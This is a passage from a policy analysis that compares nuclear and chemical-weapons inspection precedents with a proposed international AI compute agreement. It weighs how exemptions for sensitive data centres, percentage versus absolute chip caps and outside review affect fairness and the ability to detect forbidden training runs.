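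The arrangement was still unequal. The Soviet Union refused to make a similar offer. The United States and Britain remained the "sole judges" of which sites to withhold on security grounds, and Goldschmidt compared them to a traveller who may choose which suitcases the customs officers open. He also doubted that the IAEA would spend much on inspections with no practical value. The IAEA later neglected the American list, as he had expected, so American companies rarely ran the risk of espionage that Johnson had offered to share.

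When Romania asked in March 1968 for controls on nuclear and non-nuclear states alike, American diplomats replied that inspecting the Soviet Union would not make Romania any safer. They said Romania's safety depended on other non-nuclear states not acquiring the bomb. This was largely true, because the treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep its weapons.

The answer would fail for an AI agreement that capped everyone's training runs. The United States and China would have made the same promise as Romania, and would be the states most able to break it. Inspecting them would do more for a small country's security than inspecting that country's neighbours.

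### Why some states refuse the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol reopened the argument in the 1990s because non-nuclear states were asked to accept more inspection. Kerr and Nikitin write that a government must, among other things, describe the use and contents of every building near its declared nuclear facilities and report its general ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle.

The United States accepted a version of the Additional Protocol partly to set an example. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* calls American acceptance "completely voluntary" and expresses the hope that it will encourage others to join. It also describes American civilian sites as open to the same inspections as sites in non-nuclear states, except where the national-security exclusion applies.

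According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Egypt has refused the protocol on the grounds that it will take on no more obligations until Israel joins the NPT or agrees to a regional zone free of nuclear weapons. Ending the American exclusion would not meet that condition. Other non-nuclear states argue that their existing safeguards are enough and that the protocol is an unnecessary burden.

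Brazil's reasons have changed. In the 1960s it rejected the NPT itself as an affront to its sovereignty and an obstacle to peaceful nuclear explosions, as the National Security Archive records. It joined in 1998, but its 2008 national defence strategy rules out any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers make progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also has secrets to protect. In 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing its uranium centrifuges in full, saying it had to guard their design.

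One way to judge the fairness argument is to ask what would change a government's mind. Egypt has named a condition that others could in principle meet, so its complaint about unequal obligations deserves to be taken seriously, although the complaint also gives Egypt leverage over Israel. Brazil's condition is so broad that nobody can say when the nuclear powers will have met it. The protocol would also expose centrifuges and naval work that Brazil would want to shield even in a fair system.

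Most states have accepted the protocol despite the inequality. By October 2024 the James Martin Center counted 51 non-nuclear states with significant nuclear activities and a protocol in force. It named eight states with such activities that had not begun to negotiate one. Three of them, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, are outside the NPT's bargain and have or are widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The other five are Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Venezuela. Japan, Germany and Italy, whose governments had complained loudest in 1967, accepted more inspection while the inequality remained. Japan's protocol took effect in 1999 and those of Germany and Italy in 2004, all before the American one.

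Unfairness alone rarely explains a state's refusal. It matters most when the state has another reason to refuse, because it gives the state an argument that other governments find hard to answer.

Refusing to join could have worse consequences under an AI agreement. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes allowing only states with certified rules for frontier AI to import advanced chips. A ban on sales would be hard to evade because many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers. The ban would most affect states that import all their chips, and would affect China much less because it makes some of its own. Importers might then join an agreement they considered unfair, and have little enthusiasm for reporting suspicions or enforcing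 it.

### The 1998 American law on chemical inspections

A state can also make an equal treaty unequal through its own laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same duties. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent for governments that must bind private companies to a treaty. But the same act lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. It also forbids sending samples that inspectors collect in the country to a laboratory abroad.

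The convention grants neither privilege. It lets a host protect secrets through managed access, but not turn inspectors away. A president who refused an inspection would act lawfully at home but could still put the United States in breach of the treaty. The convention also lets inspectors send samples to approved laboratories in other countries, and requires more than one laboratory to analyse them. Under the American ban, any off-site testing of American samples must take place in the United States, so foreign governments must trust laboratories under the jurisdiction of the state they suspect.

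Critics of the act warned that other countries would copy these limits, but it is uncertain how far they did. A minister or legislator citing the American act as the model would be better evidence of copying than a similar clause in another country's law, because governments have their own reasons to distrust foreign laboratories. The practical effect is also hard to measure, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection and so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one.

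The act still makes American diplomacy harder. An American official who asks another government to let samples leave its territory has to explain why the United States will not do the same. Any government that wants to keep inspectors out can cite the presidential power when the United States objects.

In a law carrying out an AI agreement, Congress could ban sending records abroad and let the president refuse inspection visits. The ban would do limited harm if inspectors could rerun workloads at the site on computers that each side had supplied. The power to refuse visits would be far more damaging. Every government could pass such a law, but a small state that used it might face sanctions or lose its supply of chips, while the United States or China could more easily ignore protests.

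### A percentage or a number of chips

The size of an exemption can also make an equal rule unequal. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^26 FLOP and lets every state keep 10% of its computing capacity uninspected. If one state has 10 million H100-equivalents and another has 20,000, the larger may keep a million uninspected and the smaller 2,000. At 40% utilisation, the larger state's exempt chips would reach the cap in about three days, while the smaller state's would need about four years.

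Each state follows the same rule and opens the same share of its chips to inspection. But the large state can use its exempt chips to break the cap between two weekly reports, while the small state could hardly break it before its chips became obsolete. A percentage exemption also covers more chips as the industry grows. If the large state tripled its stock, its exemption would rise to three million chips without any change to the rule.

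The alternative is an equal absolute cap, which gives every state the same number of exempt chips.

| Exemption | Large state's exempt chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Small state's exempt chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of capacity | 1,000,000 | 3 days | 2,000 | 4 years |
| 2,000 chips each | 2,000 | 4 years | 2,000 | 4 years |
| 8,000 chips each | 8,000 | 1 year | 8,000 | 1 year |
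| 100,000 chips each | 100,000 | 29 days | 20,000 (all) | 146 days |

With a cap of 8,000 chips, both states would need a year to complete a forbidden run, so each gives the other the same warning. The large state would have to open 99.92% of its capacity and the small state only 60%. The large state's government might call that discrimination too, but the danger to other states depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. Scher and colleagues make this point about unmonitored chips in general.

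A generous absolute cap of 100,000 chips would exempt the small state, and every other state of its size, from inspection altogether. The large state could still finish a forbidden run in a month.

Equal caps also favour states with many allies. If 30 allied governments pooled 8,000 exempt chips each, the 240,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, ignoring losses from spreading a run over many sites. The United States has far more formal allies than China, so Beijing would probably raise this objection early. The agreement could forbid states to lend their allowances or let foreigners use their exempt chips, but inspectors would struggle to enforce this at sites they are not allowed to enter.

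### The case for accepting partial coverage

Supporters of a large exemption can argue that the choice is between inspecting most of a frontier state's chips and inspecting none. Canada reasoned this way in 1967 when it accepted that the Soviet Union would stay closed. In the example, inspectors would watch nine million chips they would otherwise not see. Most of these would belong to commercial companies, which train the leading models.

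Weaker states also gain from inspections of one another. In December 1967 an American official, Philip Farley, proposed dropping the NPT's binding safeguards, partly because they made the treaty discriminatory. The US disarmament agency objected that non-nuclear countries needed assurance about their rivals, citing Egypt's suspicions of Israel. The agency prevailed, according to the U.S. Department of State history. Two neighbours with modest AI industries might likewise want inspectors in each other's data centres, whatever the United States and China did.

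Identical inspection procedures would also be unfair, because they would impose very different harms at sensitive and ordinary sites. A visit to a weather bureau's cluster might inconvenience its staff, while a careless visit to an intelligence agency's cluster could expose an informant. On this view, a fair agreement asks each state to give up about the same amount of security, which may mean lighter checks for the states with the most to lose.

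Scher and colleagues would vary the checks partly to make the agreement easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept. They would also do so because a data centre that once trained frontier models could contribute most to a forbidden run, and so may need the closest monitoring. These two aims can conflict. A military cluster of 100,000 chips is both highly sensitive and highly capable, so light monitoring would make the agreement easier to accept, but the risk of a forbidden run would call for close monitoring.

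Scher and colleagues warn that different procedures "might hurt the viability of the agreement if it is viewed as unfair". Their warning is credible because they want the agreement to succeed and wrote the provision themselves. They do not estimate how many states might object or stay out.

### The case against exempting the strongest

Opponents can reply that the exemption covers the activity the agreement exists to prevent. Armed forces have strong reasons to build the most capable systems and keep them secret. If the agreement leaves them a million chips, it restrains companies and weak states while letting the most dangerous projects continue.

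The example supports them. Without any agreement, the large state's 10 million chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in seven hours. Under the agreement, a secret run of that size on the exempt 10% of chips would take three days. Other states have given up their freedom to train large models in return for less than three days of delay. Partial coverage would achieve more if the limit were much higher. An agreement with the same exemption would lengthen a run of 10^28 FLOP from 29 days to 292, which might be long enough for someone to notice. But 10^28 FLOP is ten times the loosest training limit among the proposals compared earlier.

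A large exemption could also lead other states to refuse inspection. Officials who hear that exempt computing is vital to American or Chinese security may conclude that their own country needs some too. Refusals can then spread between rivals, as the National Security Archive describes happening with the NPT. Pakistan would not join because India would not, and Argentina and Chile held back because of Brazil.

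In the example, such refusals would matter less than the exemption that provoked them. Fifty states with 20,000 chips each would have to refuse inspection entirely to hide as many chips as the large state could under its 10% exemption. The political loss might be greater, because the United States and China would need these states to report smuggled chips and support sanctions.

The strength of each side's case depends on the agreement. A military exemption does little harm if states promise only to declare commercial training runs. Under a training cap, the opponents have the better argument whenever the exempt chips could complete a forbidden run before anyone could respond. Calling such an agreement a first step would not answer their objection unless the agreement also committed the large states to shrink the exemption.

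### Six tests for an exemption

These arguments suggest six conditions that an acceptable exemption should meet.

- **Open to every party.** Any state with a sensitive site can apply on the same terms, which prevents a permanent privileged class.
- **Small in absolute terms.** The agreement limits the number of H100-equivalents, so that a rich state cannot hide enough to break the central rule quickly.
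- **Declared.** Other states know how much computing is exempt, even if only a few officials know where it is.
- **Replaced by other evidence.** The host offers something in place of ordinary access, such as power records or proof that fast links do not leave the building.
- **Reviewable by someone else.** The state that benefits does not have the last word.
- **Limited in time.** The exemption ends on a fixed date unless the state justifies it again.

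Existing arrangements meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | American nuclear exclusion | Submarine fuel under paragraph 14 | Managed access to chemical sites | Sensitive sites in the draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to every party | No | Yes, among non-nuclear states | Yes | Yes |
| Small in absolute terms | No limit | No limit | Only what the host covers | No limit |
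| Declared | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replaced by other evidence | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewable | No | Partly | Yes, after the visit | Yes, but the United States and China have vetoes |
| Limited in time | No | Until peaceful use resumes | Ends with the visit | No |

The American nuclear exclusion meets none of the conditions, yet it has done little damage because it hides no breach of the treaty. The conditions therefore matter most where an exempt site could be used to break a promise its owner has made. Managed access to chemical sites meets them best. But the same procedure would let a data centre's operator pause a forbidden run until the inspectors had left, so an exemption can be fair and still leave inspectors unable to catch a violator.

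The draft AI agreement would need to limit the size of exemptions, set an expiry date for them and, as suggested earlier, bar countries from vetoing decisions about their own sites. It might also need to change how it grants other exceptions. Its technical body can authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, even above the training limit, but the United States and China can each veto them. A third country could therefore have its own projects refused under the same clause that allowed its rivals' projects.

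The imagined data centre shows how demanding these conditions are. Under a training cap of 10^26 FLOP, the intelligence agency's 5,000 H100-equivalents would fit within an allowance of 8,000. But if the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the safe allowance would drop below 5,000 after about five months. A two-year exemption would therefore be too long unless it shrank on a fixed schedule.

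Better evidence can make up for some of this. If inspectors could confirm that slow links divided the 5,000 chips into small groups, the state could reasonably keep more chips under lighter checks. Without such evidence, other states can judge only by the number of chips, so that number has to stay low.

### What Washington and Beijing would resist

Both governments could easily accept an exemption open to every party, since they would lose little by sharing it. Both would probably find outside review the hardest condition to accept. The United States has insisted on deciding for itself in its nuclear exclusion and in the 1998 chemical law, and the Trump administration rejects global control of AI. China lets the IAEA visit only the nuclear sites it has chosen to offer, and invokes sovereignty whenever it discusses AI governance. The nuclear and chemical precedents come from other fields,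 and either government might concede more to obtain an AI agreement it badly wanted.

A limit on the number of exempt chips would be harder for the United States if it kept its lead in computing, because it would have more chips to open to inspection. Whether 8,000 exempt chips would be enough for its armed forces depends on how they use AI. If each of the Pentagon's three million workers used 20,000 tokens a day, about 350 chips running constantly could serve them all, at the rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip assumed earlier. If AI agents used a million tokens a day on behalf of each worker, the Pentagon would need more than 17,000 chips, even if demand were spread evenly over the day. Much of that work is unclassified and could run on inspected computers, but the classified share may grow quickly.

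China might prefer to exempt an equal number of chips rather than an equal percentage, since export controls have limited its supply. It would have more trouble with declarations, because an honest count of its military chips could help Washington tighten those controls. China's nuclear protocol allows no visits, which suggests that it would also be slow to offer evidence gathered on site.

Negotiators could make review easier to accept by limiting what the reviewers decide. A panel with one member from each power and a third approved by both would decide only whether the evidence was good enough for the exempt chips to stay on. It would not order access to any site. A government that found the panel's questions too intrusive could keep its secrets by declining to answer and switching the chips off, as under the draft agreement. But neither Washington nor Beijing has given any sign that it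 would let a foreigner cast the deciding vote.
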